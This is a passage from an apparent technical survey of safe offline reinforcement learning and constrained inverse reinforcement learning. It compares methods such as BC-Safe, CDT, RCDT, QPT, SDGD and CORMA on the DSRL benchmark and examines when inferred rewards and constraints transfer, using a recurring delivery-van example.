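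Most recent work tests such methods on DSRL, a benchmark with recorded data for 38 simulated tasks. The tasks involve robots that walk, push objects or press buttons, and cars that drive through traffic. The usual safety score is cost divided by the limit, so 1 or less counts as safe. Return is usually scaled so that the worst recorded trajectory scores 0 and the best scores 1.

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 34 of these tasks. Behaviour cloning on all the data met the cost limit in 7 of them, while BC-Safe met it in 28. In the driving tasks, however, BC-Safe's average return was 0.18, compared with 0.42 for behaviour cloning on all the data. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested BC-Safe on all 38 tasks with a stricter limit of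 10, which it met on 37.

A simple filter is therefore hard to beat on safety when the data contain enough acceptable trajectories. It loses performance because it discards a whole trajectory for one unsafe passage, even if the rest shows how to do the task well. The policy is also trained for the specific safety limit used in filtering.

### Making the limit an input

A policy can instead take the limit as an input, so the developer can change the limit without retraining. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), from 2023, does this with a Transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. For each step of a recorded trajectory, the developer computes the total reward and total cost from that step onward. The network learns to predict the recorded action from these two totals and the recent history. At deployment, the developer enters a desired total reward and the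 cost limit, and after each step the program subtracts that step's reward and cost from them.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the policy for a target return R and target cost C is

π(a | s, R, C) = π_β(a | s) · P(R, C | s, a) / P(R, C | s)

Here π_β is the policy that produced the data, and the probabilities describe what happened after each action in the recordings. An action becomes more likely if it often led to exactly the requested totals.

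Suppose the city allows two school trips in each five-day week, and the learner has only the original driver's records. Of the recorded weeks with exactly two school trips, 40% had one on Monday, so the van takes the school street on Monday with probability 0.4. If it does, one school trip remains for the other four days, and Tuesday's probability is 0.25. If it doesn't, Tuesday's probability is 0.5. The van makes exactly two school trips every week. If the developer enters a limit of 1 instead, Monday's probability falls to 0.2.

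The accuracy of these probabilities depends on the data used to estimate them. The driver made exactly two school trips in only about 5% of weeks, and weeks with none are far rarer. A learner asked for a week without school trips can still use a fifth of the recorded weeks to choose Friday's trip, because it needs only weeks in which Friday's trip avoided the school. To choose Wednesday's trip, it needs weeks in which the trips from Wednesday to Friday all avoided the school, and only 0.8% of weeks qualify. Data are scarcest at the start of an episode, because the learner then needs examples that meet the whole requirement.

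### What the guarantees require

Bai and colleagues analyse this dependence on data. Let α be the probability that a recorded trajectory has exactly the requested return and cost, H the number of steps, and ε the largest probability that a step turns out differently from a deterministic prediction. They prove that the gap between the request and the result is at most a constant times

ε(1/α + 2)H²

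Because of the term 1/α, a rare combination, such as a high return at a low cost, is unreliable even if high returns and low costs are each common. The factor ε reflects chance outcomes in the recordings, which a policy cannot copy.

For cost, the inequality they print limits only how far the result can fall below the request. Safety needs a limit on how far it can rise above it. Hu and colleagues state a bound in that direction for a simplified problem in which each step costs 0 or 1. With high probability, the policy's cost exceeds that of the optimal policy by at most

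ε(1/α + 3)H² − Hσ

where σ is how much their training method raises the probability of choosing the lowest-cost action. Even a small amount of chance makes this bound weak. If one step in a million is unpredictable, an episode has 1,000 steps and 1% of trajectories match the request, the first term is 103. A typical limit in these benchmarks is 10. The theory explains why coverage matters, but does not certify a policy for a long task.

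### Learning what actions lead to

CDT selects actions to match a target cost, although a cost limit is only a ceiling. It also has no mechanism for favoring safe actions when the data contain few examples of the requested cost. Three methods from 2026 address these weaknesses by using the reward and cost labels more fully.

Bai and colleagues' method, RCDT, changes the training. It gives each recorded trajectory τ the weight

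W(τ) = exp(αR(τ)) · sigmoid(γ(c_lim − C(τ)))

where R and C are the trajectory's return and cost, c_lim is a reference cost, and α and γ are settings (this α is not the coverage probability above). The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so trajectories above the reference fade out instead of disappearing. With γ = 0.1, a trajectory 30 units below the reference counts 20 times as much as one 30 units above it with the same return. RCDT also trains a reward critic and a cost critic, and adds a penalty on predicted cost. The penalty grows and shrinks in the same way as a Lagrange multiplier, but it follows a reference level that stays fixed during training, and the developer still chooses the actual limit at deployment.

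RCDT had lower average cost and higher average return than CDT in all three groups of tasks. Return rose most in the driving tasks, from 0.40 to 0.69. On three walking and swimming tasks, removing the cost penalty from RCDT left returns the same but raised costs. For the swimming robot, cost rose from 0.46 to 0.82 of the limit.

Hu and colleagues' method, QPT, uses similar predictions during both training and deployment. At each step, it generates several candidate actions by entering different targets for return and cost. It discards the candidates whose predicted future cost exceeds the remaining allowance, then takes the remaining action with the highest predicted reward. If a developer asks for a combination of return and cost that no recorded trajectory achieved, QPT falls back on the best recorded trajectory within the cost limit, because its training data pair such requests with that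 trajectory.

On a simulated hopping robot, a version of QPT without any of its additions exceeded the limit by 49% and earned a return of only 0.04, while the complete method used 45% of the limit and earned 0.88. QPT trains two networks for each prediction and computes training targets from the smaller of their two estimates. The smaller estimate is the cautious choice for reward but the optimistic one for cost, which works against safety.

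SDGD, from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, plans a stretch of behaviour at once instead of choosing one action at a time. It uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps until a plausible trajectory remains. The trajectories should follow the distribution

p(τ | l) ∝ p_β(τ) · 1[C(τ) ≤ l] · exp(λR(τ))

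The first factor is the distribution of the recorded data. The second removes every trajectory whose cost exceeds the limit l, and the third favours high returns. The first two factors alone give the conditioning that BC-Safe carries out by filtering. The condition is a cost of at most l, whereas CDT conditions on a cost of exactly l. The driver's weeks with at most two school trips average about 1.9 school trips per week.

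The diffusion model receives the limit as an input. To strengthen the limit's effect, SDGD computes each noise-removal step with and without it and exaggerates the difference. A separate reward network then adjusts the trajectory towards higher reward. Since high reward and high cost often occur together, this adjustment could undo the effect of the limit. Chen and colleagues therefore train the reward network to give a very low score to any trajectory that incurs a cost in its first few steps, which the robot carries out before it plans again.

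A variant with the two roles swapped, using the limit as the nudge and the reward as the input, broke the limit on all five reported tasks. On the hopping robot, its cost was 1.92 times the limit, compared with 0.34 times for SDGD. The planner is slow, though, making 2.1 decisions per second on a professional graphics card.

### How reliable are the scores?

The table compares each method with BC-Safe if both were run on the same tests. The returns are averages over the driving tasks, where the methods differ most.

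| Method | Cost limits tested | Tasks within the limit | BC-Safe in the same tests | Driving return, method / BC-Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCDT | Three per task, between 10 and 80 | 29 of 34 | 28 of 34 | 0.69 / 0.18 |
| QPT | 10 | 38 of 38 | 37 of 38 | 0.71 / 0.36 |
| SDGD | 10 | 36 of 38 | Not included | 0.42 / not included |

RCDT and QPT are hardly any safer than BC-Safe, but they do much more of the task while staying within the limit.

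The counts for RCDT are also more lenient than they look, because Bai and colleagues average the cost ratio over three limits. A policy that ignored its input and always had a cost of 30 would have ratios of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 for limits of 20, 40 and 80. The average is 0.875, so the policy would count as safe even though it exceeds the strictest limit by 50%.

For each method, Hu and colleagues reported the configuration with the highest evaluation return among those within the limit. This makes every method look somewhat better than it would on a fresh test. QPT had a perfect safety record but failed at both tasks where a simulated car has to press buttons. Its return was negative in both, which means it did worse than the worst recorded trajectory.

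Results from different papers are hard to compare even when the tasks and the limit are the same. CDT met a limit of 10 on 23 of the 38 tasks in Hu and colleagues' tests, but on only 16 of them in Chen and colleagues' tests. SDGD's costs were 2.7 and 4.6 times the limit in the two tasks it failed. A lack of acceptable data doesn't seem to be the cause, since other methods trained on the same data met the limit in both tasks.

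### Several limits at once

Filtering becomes much harder when a robot must meet several constraints at once, such as avoiding collisions and staying within a speed range. If 30% of trajectories meet each of three limits independently, only 2.7% meet all three.

*CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with BC-Safe on 10 tasks with two or three constraints. CORMA met all the limits on all 10 tasks, while BC-Safe did so on only one, in which a drone flies in circles. On that task, CORMA earned 88% of the possible return and BC-Safe earned 43%.

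If the developer sets the target return too high, the policy will break a limit to reach it, and each limit may allow a different return. CORMA therefore trains one network per constraint to predict a suitable return from the remaining allowance. To train each network, it takes the half of the trajectories that use the least of that constraint's allowance, then keeps only the fifth of that half with the highest returns. Another network weights the predictions according to the current state.

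Each prediction has a mean μᵢ and a variance vᵢ, and the combined target has the mean

μ = Σ(wᵢμᵢ/vᵢ) / Σ(wᵢ/vᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight. Confident predictions, which have a small variance, count for more. If the collision network predicts a return of 80 with variance 100, the speed network predicts 50 with variance 25, and both have equal weight, the target is 56. This is a compromise, not a minimum. If the speed limit really allows no more than 50, the policy still receives a request for slightly too much.

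In their most informative test, Ni and colleagues removed every trajectory that met all the required limits at once, which would have left BC-Safe with nothing to copy. CORMA still met the limits on all 12 tasks by combining parts of different trajectories, with an average return of 80%. A version of CDT that takes several limits as inputs met them on only one task. CORMA reached 93% to 98% of the tightest limit, so it had little room for error.

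In the delivery van example, the varied data could come from a fleet in which some drivers avoid the school, others avoid the nursery, and nobody avoids both on the same day. A learner could form a route that avoids both by joining the first part of one driver's route to the second part of another's, if the two routes meet at a junction. It could not form such a route from the records of a single driver who always passes the school.

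### How far the new limits lie from the data

Changing a policy's input is easy, but the new limit may require behavior that isn't in the recordings. The tests provide little evidence about this case. Hu and colleagues could train BC-Safe for a limit of 10 on all 38 tasks, so every dataset must contain some trajectories within that limit. SDGD's main results use the same limit. Chen and colleagues also tested limits of 10, 20 and 30 on four tasks with a single trained model, and raised the limit from 1 to 3 to 10 during an episode. SDGD's cost stayed below the active limit in each case.

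When Bai and colleagues trained RCDT on only the 60% of trajectories with the lowest returns, its return on the hopping robot fell from 0.80 to 0.46, but it stayed within the limit on all five tasks tested. Because they sorted trajectories by return and not by cost, many low-cost trajectories may have remained. The experiment therefore shows that RCDT can stay safe without good examples of the task, but it doesn't show whether RCDT still needs examples of safe behavior.

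Ni and colleagues measure the distance directly. For N limits, they compare a new combination κ with the nearest combination κ′ in the data:

d = √[(1/N) Σ((κᵢ − κ′ᵢ)/κ′ᵢ)²]

In these tests, a shift counts as slight if the distance is up to 5%, moderate up to 10% and severe up to 15%. If only one of three limits changes, a severe shift can move that limit by up to 26%. CORMA met all the limits on nine tasks with slight shifts. Results for moderate and severe shifts are reported for only one task, the circling drone, and CORMA met the limits there too.

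These changes are small. If no recorded trajectory had gone below a particular limit, halving that limit alone would be a distance of 50%, more than three times the largest shift tested. With three constraints, CORMA met the limits in only 11 of 15 cases where the combination of limits appears in the data, although it had met slightly shifted limits on all nine tasks. On one task, a car driving in circles, it failed on two of the five combinations that appear in the data but succeeded on the one that does not. How demanding the limits are seems to matter more than whether they appear in the data.

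### Learning from examples of unacceptable behaviour

All of these methods need a cost for every recorded step. Sometimes nobody can write the cost function, but people can still point to recordings of behaviour they never want repeated. The developer then has a large unlabelled dataset that mixes acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and a smaller set of unacceptable examples. A single expert dataset lacks these examples, so nothing in it distinguishes the driver's school trips from the ring road trips.

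*SafeDICE* (2023) was an early method for this setting. It works with occupancy measures and estimates how to reweight the recordings so that the learner imitates them without the unacceptable part. Suppose a share α of the unlabelled data is unacceptable. Then

ρ_U = αρ_N + (1 − α)ρ_P

where ρ_U is the occupancy measure of the unlabelled data, ρ_N that of the unacceptable behaviour and ρ_P that of the acceptable behaviour. Solving for the last gives

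ρ_P = (ρ_U − αρ_N) / (1 − α)

No share of time can be negative, so α cannot exceed the smallest value of ρ_U/ρ_N.

If the city supplies examples of single trips past the school, ρ_N is 100% school street. The driver's records are 80% school street, so α can be at most 0.8. Subtracting with α = 0.8 removes every trip past the school and leaves only the ring-road trips.

The calculation is more sensitive to errors in α when people judge whole trajectories. Suppose the city marks some weeks with three or more school trips as unacceptable. Of the driver's weeks, 94% are of this kind, and the school street makes up 82.6% of the trips in them, only slightly more than the 80% in all the records. Subtracting with the correct α of 0.942 leaves 38% school street, which meets the limit. An estimate of 0.90 leaves 57%, and one of 0.96 leaves only 17%. When most of the data are unacceptable, a small error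 in the estimated share can make the result unsafe.

A mark on a whole week also doesn't show which trip was the problem. *SafeMIL* (2026) addresses this with multiple instance learning, a technique for learning from labels on groups rather than on their members. In its standard form, a group is positive if at least one member is. SafeMIL learns a cost that predicts whether a state-action pair is risky, then trains a policy to avoid risky pairs. *OSIL* (2026) starts from a constrained Markov decision process. It replaces the unknown reward objective with a lower bound that can be obtained from the recordings, and learns a cost model that estimates how likely behaviour is to be unacceptable. In their experiments, both methods produced safer policies than several baselines without losing reward.

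A second expert can also supply behaviour that the first one lacks. *DexDICE* (2026) combines two experts. The simplest combination would alternate between two drivers. If the second driver passes the school on only 20% of trips, following that driver on two-thirds of trips and the original driver on the rest brings the average to 0.4. But the developer must know the cost of a school trip and the limit to work out that fraction.

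### A limit or only a direction?

Examples of unacceptable behaviour show the learner what to do less often, but not necessarily how much less. In the subtraction above, the city's limit of 40% corresponds to α = 2/3 and a limit of 10% to α = 7/9, but the examples would be trips past the school in both cases. If the learner treats all such trips as unacceptable, it will never drive past the school, which is safe but stricter than the city asked for.

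Judgements of whole weeks carry more information. A marked week with three school trips shows that three are too many. It doesn't show that two are acceptable, because an unlabelled week with two may be one that nobody has judged. If all the marked weeks have five school trips, they show only that five are too many. To find the limit, the developer also needs weeks that someone has confirmed as acceptable, preferably ones close to it.

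Learning a cost for single trips is not enough either. Multiple instance learning usually assumes that one bad member makes the whole group bad, which fits a rule such as "never hit a pedestrian" but not a limit of two school trips a week, where no single trip is unacceptable. The scale of a learned cost is also arbitrary, because doubling every cost and the limit leaves the same policies safe. A value of 0.4 therefore can't be interpreted until someone relates the learned cost to actual school trips.

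The city may change its rule again. If it lowers the allowance from two school trips a week to one, the marked weeks are still unacceptable, but weeks with exactly two trips become unacceptable too, and none of the examples show this. If it raises the allowance to three, about 22% of the driver's weeks above the old allowance become acceptable, and any marks on them are wrong. In either case, a learned cost may still rank the school street correctly, and the developer can adjust the penalty or the limit and test the result.

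If the city instead restricts the ring road, a learner that avoids the old examples will use that road more, because ring road trips make up a smaller share of those examples than of the driver's records as a whole. The developer then needs new examples, but with a stated cost function they could recompute the cost of every recorded trip. A policy trained to take limits on the old cost would still need retraining, because those limits apply to school trips, not ring road trips.

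## Can the expert's goal be recovered and pursued under new constraints?

A learned cost for school trips is of little use once the city restricts the ring road instead. A learner that knew what the driver was trying to achieve could adapt to either rule. Inverse reinforcement learning offers a way to do this: infer the reward that the driver's behaviour maximises, then plan again from scratch with the new constraint imposed. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, state the aim formally. Among the policies whose expected cost is within the new limit d, the learner looks for the one that earns the most of the expert's true reward r_E:

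maximise R_E(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

The condition C(π) ≤ d does not depend on the reward. If the developer states the cost correctly and the planner can predict each policy's cost, the resulting policy is safe even if the inferred reward is completely wrong.

An error in the reward reduces task performance instead. Suppose the inferred reward r̂ is within ε of r_E for every state-action pair. Then any policy's average reward under r̂ is within ε of its average reward under r_E. Whatever the constraint is, the best safe policy under r̂ therefore has an average reward under r_E at most 2ε below that of the best safe policy under r_E.

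Safety and performance are harder to separate if the expert avoided dangers that nobody wrote down, such as flooding on the river road. If the inferred reward omits the flooding, a van using it can obey every stated rule and still drive into floodwater.

The main difficulty is that behaviour does not determine the reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any driver's behaviour. A common remedy is to assume that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random its actions are. With one choice per trip and a bonus of weight 1, the expert takes each road with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the road's reward. If no constraint affected the driver, the 80:20 split implies that the school street's reward is log 4, or about 1.39, higher than the ring road's.

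### Which rewards explain a constrained expert?

In their 2023 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour asked what can be inferred if the expert was itself under constraints that the developer knows. Their Theorem 4.5 gives every reward for which a policy is optimal, provided the limits leave some room to spare. With the entropy bonus, these are the rewards of the form

r(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) + [η(s) − γ E η(s′)] + Σᵢ ξᵢ cᵢ(s, a)

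The first term comes directly from the expert's action probabilities.

The second is called potential shaping. Here η can be any function of the state, and s′ is the next state. Along a trajectory, the amount subtracted for reaching a state cancels the amount added on the following step, so only η at the starting state remains. Every policy starts from the same states, so shaping changes every policy's value by the same amount.

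The third term contains the costs of active constraints, meaning those where the expert's expected cost is exactly at the limit. Each multiplier ξᵢ can be any non-negative number. An expert constrained by these limits behaves just like an unconstrained one whose reward is r − Σ ξᵢcᵢ, so the data can't be used to separate the original reward from the penalty deducted from it. If the expert's expected cost is below the limit, there is no penalty and this part of the ambiguity disappears.

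### A limit can hide how much the expert wants something

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour illustrate this with an expert who repeatedly chooses between two actions with rewards 0 and 2. Without a constraint, the expert would choose the second action with probability e²/(1 + e²), or about 0.88. The constraint limits that probability to 3/4, so the expert chooses the second action with probability 3/4 and the first with probability 1/4.

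A developer who ignores the limit infers that the second action is worth log 3, or 1.10, more than the first. The true difference is 2, and the missing 0.90 is the multiplier. A developer who takes the limit into account can infer only that the difference is at least 1.10. A difference of 5, for example, explains the same behaviour.

The table shows how often the learner would choose the second action if it planned with each of these rewards under a new rule. The rows for limits of 0.85 and 1/2, and for the limit on the first action, extend the published example.

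| New rule | True difference, 2 | Limit ignored, 1.10 | Also consistent, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second action at most 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second action at most 3/4, as before | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Second action at most 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| No limit | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| First action at most 0.2, no other limit | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

All the choices obey the new rule. The inferred rewards agree with the true reward when the limit stays the same or gets tighter, but can lead to the wrong choice when the limit is relaxed or replaced.

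A tighter original limit can reverse the expert's apparent preference. If the expert may choose the second action at most 25% of the time, a developer who ignores the limit infers that the first action is better by 1.10. With the limit removed, the learner would still choose the second action 25% of the time, while the expert would choose it 88% of the time.

### When only the constraints change

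The pattern in the table holds more generally. The argument below is derived from Theorem 4.5, but the paper does not state the result. It assumes that the developer knows the expert's policy exactly, the expert maximises reward plus the entropy bonus, the learner plans with the same bonus, and the dynamics stay fixed.

Suppose the expert had one constraint, with cost c. Theorem 4.5 applies both to the true reward and to any other reward r̂ that explains the expert, so they can differ only by

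r̂ − r_E = shaping + δc

where δ is the difference between their multipliers. Shaping is harmless because it shifts every policy's value equally. The rest of the error changes a policy's value by δ times its expected cost.

If the expert was below its limit, both multipliers and δ are zero. The learner then finds the right policy under any new constraint, including one on a different cost.

If the expert was exactly at its limit, tightening that limit is also harmless. Under either reward, the best policy will be exactly at the new limit. If it were below the new limit, it would also have been best under the old, looser limit, but the best policy there was exactly at the old limit. Every policy that could be best therefore has the same cost, so δ times the cost is the same for all of them, and the two rewards select the same policy.

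This argument fails if the developer relaxes the limit, because the best policy under one reward may stay below the new limit while the best policy under the other reaches it. It also fails if the developer replaces the constraint, because policies that satisfy the new constraint can differ in their cost under the old one. If the developer keeps the old limit and adds another constraint, the inferred reward still gives the right policy as long as the old limit remains active under both rewards.

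The harmless cases have a simpler description. Taking log π_E as the inferred reward, the reward plus the entropy bonus equals

−Σ ρ(s) · KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_E(·|s))

where ρ(s) is the share of time the learner spends in state s. Planning therefore finds the safe policy whose action probabilities are closest to the expert's in the states the learner visits. For the van, this gives the same mixture of roads as reweighting the recorded trips. Planning changes only the action probabilities, so it cannot rely on lucky outcomes. But it gives the developer nothing better than the nearest safe imitation. When a looser or different limit would allow something better, one expert's data may not reveal what that is.

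The learner also has to keep the entropy bonus when it plans. In the earlier example, the expert could choose the better action only a quarter of the time. If the limit falls to a fifth, a learner with the bonus chooses that action a fifth of the time, which is correct. Without the bonus, it never chooses that action, because the inferred reward ranks it below the other action.

### Actions the expert never took

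Under the entropy model, every action has some probability, which exact data would reveal but real data often do not. Suppose the driver takes the river road once in 1,000 trips and waits at the depot once in a million. If the city bans the other two roads, planning with the exact reward sends the van along the river on 99.9% of trips. If the two frequencies were swapped, the van would wait at the depot on 99.9% of trips. In either case, a dataset of 100 trips has about a 90% chance of showing neither choice.

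Other models of the expert allow some actions to have a probability of exactly zero. In that case, Theorem 4.5 has a fourth term, which can subtract any amount from the reward of an action that the expert never takes. So the data can show that such an action was not attractive enough to choose, but not how bad it was.

Lazzati and Metelli consider how to choose when the developer has no further information. One option is to pick any reward that explains the expert, which they call a best-case approach because it works only if the guess is good. Another is to minimise the largest loss over all such rewards, which can be too cautious and hard to compute. They prefer to minimise the average loss. Since a policy's expected reward is linear in the reward function, this is the same as planning with the average of these rewards.

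The average depends on how the rewards are weighted. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 implicitly favours some expert policies over others. They remove this bias by choosing a different set of rewards, which gives the average a simple formula. For an expert who always takes the same action in each state, the average is 1 for that action and 0 for the others. In states the expert never visited, it is 1/A for every action, where A is the number of actions. For an expert with the entropy bonus, the average is log π_E.

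They tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid where the arrow actions moved the agent in the opposite direction from before. Some tests also blocked certain cells. The resulting policies mostly repeated the expert's actions and closely resembled policies that matched the expert's occupancy measure as well as possible. The average reward is therefore a principled default, but it still produces imitation. It also doesn't help the van choose between the river road and the depot, because the practical version avoids taking the logarithm of zero by giving every unseen action the same small probability, which leaves the two options tied again.

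### When the dynamics change too

Shaping is harmless only if each action keeps leading to the same place. Suppose a left turn at a junction leads to the market and a right turn leads to the station. Let γ = 0.9, and let η be 10 at the station and 0 everywhere else. Shaping subtracts 9 from the reward for turning right and adds 10 to the reward on the next step, at the station. That 10 is worth 9 after discounting, so the two changes cancel.

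Now suppose roadworks swap the exits, so that the left turn leads to the station. The left turn gains 9 without the earlier deduction, while the right turn loses 9 and never regains it. Turning left therefore scores 18 more than turning right, a difference unrelated to what the driver wanted.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's Theorem 4.12 shows how much a developer must know to avoid such errors completely. A learner can find the expert's optimal policy for all dynamics close to the original and all cost limits, including no limit, if and only if every reward that explains the expert equals the true reward plus a constant. The proof uses the fact that any neighbourhood of the original dynamics contains two sets of dynamics whose shaping terms have only constants in common, so any non-constant error in the reward matters under at least one of them.

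A single expert cannot meet this condition if the reward can be any function of states and actions. Even if the expert had no active constraints, reward shaping alone leaves n − 1 unknowns besides the constant, where n is the number of states.

The developer can remove the ambiguity by restricting the form of the reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, written Φw, where Φ lists the value of each feature for each state-action pair and w contains the unknown weights. Let Ξ contain the shaping terms and the constraint costs in the same format. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, with the entropy bonus, the expert's behaviour determines the reward exactly if

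rank[Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ

In other words, no reward in the chosen class, except zero, can also be written as a combination of shaping and costs.

In the two-action example, shaping and the cost together can produce any reward, so no useful class passes the test. With three roads and a limit on the school street, a class in which only the ring road's reward can vary passes. But this class assumes that the school street and the river road are equally good. The developer would have to know this already, because the constraint prevents the expert's data from revealing it.

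### The gridworld test

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the theory on a grid of 36 cells. A move succeeded 90% of the time and otherwise took the agent to a random neighbouring cell. The expert received a reward of 0.5 per step in two cells and nothing elsewhere. It could spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two forbidden areas.

They inferred the reward from the expert's exact occupancy measure, either accounting for the constraints or ignoring them. One reward class had a feature for each of the 20 cells on the edge and passed the rank test. The other had a feature for each of the 36 cells and failed because it could represent the constraint costs. The table shows the total variation distance between the learner's occupancy measure and the optimal one for the true reward. It also shows the loss in reward plus entropy after they removed the limits. Reward plus entropy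 cannot exceed about 1.9 here.

| Constraints during inference | Reward features | Distance, original limits | Distance, no limits | Loss, no limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included | 20 edge cells | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Included | All 36 cells | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Ignored | 20 edge cells | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Ignored | All 36 cells | 0.005 | 0.14 | 0.59 |

Including the constraints and using the smaller class, which has features only for edge cells, recovered the reward almost perfectly. With all 36 features, ignoring the constraints did little harm under the original limits, because the larger class could represent the missing penalty as a low reward in the forbidden areas. That low reward was wrong once the limits were removed. The smaller class could not represent the penalty properly, so when the constraints were ignored it did worse even under the original limits.

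The larger class failed the rank test but still did surprisingly well when the inference included the constraints. Passing the test guarantees success, but when a class fails, an algorithm can still choose a nearly correct reward from an ambiguous set. The experiment tested only the removal of limits, not tighter limits or new cost functions, so it provides no direct evidence for the derivation above.

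With recorded trajectories instead of exact probabilities, the learner needs more data. For a reward with d bounded features of size at most R, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that

N = (32R²/ε²) · log(2d/δ)

sufficiently long trajectories are enough to come within ε of the expert's performance with probability 1 − δ (here d and δ are the number of features and the chance of failure). For 36 features with R = 1, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this is about 23,300 trajectories. The guarantee covers only the constraints and dynamics under which the expert acted. It therefore says nothing about whether the inferred reward will transfer.

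In the master's thesis *Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning Challenges and Solutions for Real World Implementation*, Chassagne (2023) developed two algorithms that do not require knowledge of the dynamics. One of them, based on the imitation method IQ-Learn, found a reward for which the expert was optimal, but that reward did not generalise to new dynamics.

### What several experts add

A second expert with the same goal can help if it acts under different dynamics, because a shaping term that explains the first expert will usually fail to explain the second. Haoyang Cao and colleagues (2021) and Paul Rolland and colleagues (2022) gave a condition under which two unconstrained experts determine the reward up to a constant. With n states, the matrix formed by placing the two environments' shaping terms side by side must have rank 2n − 1. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour later proved that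 pairs of dynamics satisfying this condition exist arbitrarily close to any given pair.

The condition assumes exact knowledge of both experts' policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) constructs a case in which the condition holds but the inferred reward is the exact opposite of the true one. Both experts want to be in the second of two states. In one expert's environment, actions have no effect on which state comes next. In the other's, one action has a very small effect. Both experts therefore act almost at random, and a reward for being in the first state explains their behavior almost as well as the true reward. In a third environment, where the agent can control its movements, a learner with the inferred reward tries to leave the state the experts wanted to stay in.

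The 2024 paper replaces the yes-or-no condition with an angle θ that measures how different the shaping terms of the two environments are. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the inferred reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ/2)]

where η and σ depend on the problem and on the form of randomness in the experts. For small angles, halving θ makes the bound four times as large. The constants can also be enormous. With the entropy bonus, four actions and γ = 0.9, one factor in the bound is 4¹², or nearly 17 million. The theorem therefore explains which experts are useful but will rarely certify a real system.

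In simulations, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recorded one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind, then tested the inferred reward in a south wind and in a windless grid with rearranged actions. The reward transferred better with stronger winds, which made the experts' environments more different. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward from a single expert can transfer approximately to similar dynamics, with an error that grows with the difference in dynamics. This result is consistent with Theorem 4.12, which concerns exact transfer.

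If demonstrations are hard to collect, the developer can choose where to record them. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) estimate which available environment would reveal most about the uncertain parts of the reward, and ask the expert for a demonstration there. In the available environments, the loss shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. In other environments, more demonstrations may leave some additional error, because parts of the reward may not be revealed by any available environment.

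The tests used random problems with 20 states and five actions. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations and was then tested in 1,000 new environments. The ten training environments differed from one another either by about the same amount or by varying amounts. The table gives the largest loss, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Equally different | Different to varying degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward, most informative environment each time | 2.9 | 12.6 |
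| Inferred reward, each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Inferred reward, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |

Inferring the reward did worse than cloning the expert when the demonstrations came from one environment, and better only when they came from several. GAIL did worst.

In a second test, with 100 random mazes, the active method did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. There the expert wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the ordinary cells. Villin and colleagues tested small problems and computed the policies exactly, so the results may not carry over to robots with cameras and continuous movements.

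None of these multi-expert experiments included safety constraints. Theorem 4.5 implies that different dynamics alone would not reveal a preference hidden by a limit. If every expert is at its limit on the same cost, the reward plus a positive multiple of that cost still explains all their behavior. In the two-action example, an expert with a limit of 3/4 shows that the second action is better by at least 1.10. Another with a limit of 0.85 raises this lower bound to 1.73, but neither expert rules out a difference of 5. An expert with no active limit would choose the second action 88% of the time, which would reveal the difference of 2. For the delivery van, the most useful extra records may therefore come from a driver with the same preferences on days when the school limit doesn't apply.

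## What can one expert reveal about an unstated constraint?

So far, someone has always stated the required constraint or supplied examples of behaviour that breaks it. But people leave many rules unstated. For example, someone who asks a household robot to make toast will probably not add that it must not break the plates (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023, *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*). Constraint inference tries to recover such rules from the behaviour of an expert who follows them.

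An expert's data can reveal only rules that the expert obeyed. The delivery driver passes the school on 80% of trips, so the records show no sign of the city's 0.4 limit. If anything, they suggest that the school street is acceptable and the river road, which the driver never uses, might not be.

### Rewards that the expert passed up

Most methods assume that the developer knows the expert's reward function. If the expert avoided behaviour that would have earned more reward, a constraint probably ruled it out. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) applies this idea simply. It simulates random actions and counts the trajectories that score better than the demonstration as violations, because an optimal expert would have chosen one of them if it had been allowed.

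With the rewards used earlier (10 for the school street, 7 for the ring road and 5 for the river road), a driver without constraints would take the school street every time. The ring road trips therefore suggest that school-street trips are limited, but to 0.8 rather than 0.4. The expert never takes the river road, which doesn't suggest a constraint because that road earns the least. If it earned 12, never taking it would suggest that it was banned.

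Even inferring the limit of 0.8 requires assuming that the driver is optimal, since a driver who takes the ring road for variety would leave the same records. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) acknowledges that, given a suboptimal expert, its method would probably learn false constraints that make the expert's behaviour look optimal.

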